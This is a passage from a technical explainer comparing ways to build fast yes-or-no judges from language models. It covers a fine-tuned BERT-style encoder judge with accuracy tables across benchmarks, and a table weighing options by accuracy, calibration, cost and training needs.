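The software released with these models moves any yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. Verdicts at 0.55 and 0.75 both become 0.801, so a developer who wants to send the most doubtful cases to a person should remove this step.

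### A small fine-tuned encoder

When the question never changes, a much smaller model may be enough. An encoder reads a text in both directions at once and produces no text. Adding an output layer and training on labelled examples turns it into a conventional classifier.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder with 210 million parameters to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. The encoder receives the question, the answer and the reference, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. The training set had about a million examples from 36 language models. A large model, Nemotron-Super, labeled the examples, and its labels agreed with human labels in 97.5% of 3,212 checks. Training took about 20 GPU hours.

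The table compares the encoder with general models that returned "True" or "False" without reasoning, and with a search pattern that extracts the final answer. The encoder was trained on the first three tasks but not the last three.

| Task | Search pattern | Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1% | 94.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| SQuAD-v2 | 72.3% | 84.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
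| MATH | 73.3% | 90.5% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| GPQA | 68.0% | 82.0% | 95.3% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| CoQA | 67.0% | 89.8% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP | 77.0% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |

The encoder performed comparably to judges about 60 times its size, and it needs only about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. However, the reference labels in this test came from the same model that labelled the training data. The encoder could therefore learn that model's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, which the general judges could not. This may explain part of the encoder's lead on SQuAD-v2.

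The task is also narrower than most judging, because the encoder needs a reference answer and can return only the two labels it learned. Judging whether a reply is polite would require a new set of labels and another training run. Tang and Zheng describe a test on scam calls in which fine-tuned encoders ranked cases about as well as an open decision model and ran faster.

### Choosing among them

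The best option depends on how hard the question is, how often it changes and how many verdicts the program needs.

| Option | Accuracy | Calibration | Cost | Training data | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained open model with a label readout | Close to Jev with a strong model | Often needs a fitted temperature | About 4.6 cents per million tokens for a 4B model | None | Optional |
| Jev | Behind the strongest models on hard tasks | Varies by task | 4.2 cents per million input tokens | None | No |
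| Fine-tuned open decision model | Ahead of Jev on OpenDecisions, similar on public data | Can improve or worsen | Running cost of the base model, plus training | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples | Optional |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Close to much larger judges on a fixed task | Needs checking on each task | Runs on a laptop, plus training | About a million labels in the example above | No |
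| General model that writes its reasoning | Highest on hard tasks | Final label often too confident | Much higher, and slower | None | Yes |

For a new question with a short list of answers, an open model is a sensible first choice if a developer can run one, because it needs no fine-tuning and gives full access to the probabilities. Jev saves the work of running a model, and none of the smaller open models Cook and Song tested beat it on both accuracy and ranking. Fine-tuning is most useful for a small model or a long list of specialised labels, and an encoder is most useful for one fixed question asked millions of times.

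None of the fast options replaces reasoning on problems that need several steps. A developer considering a decision model should compare it with an ordinary model of similar cost that uses a label readout, testing both on the same labelled cases.
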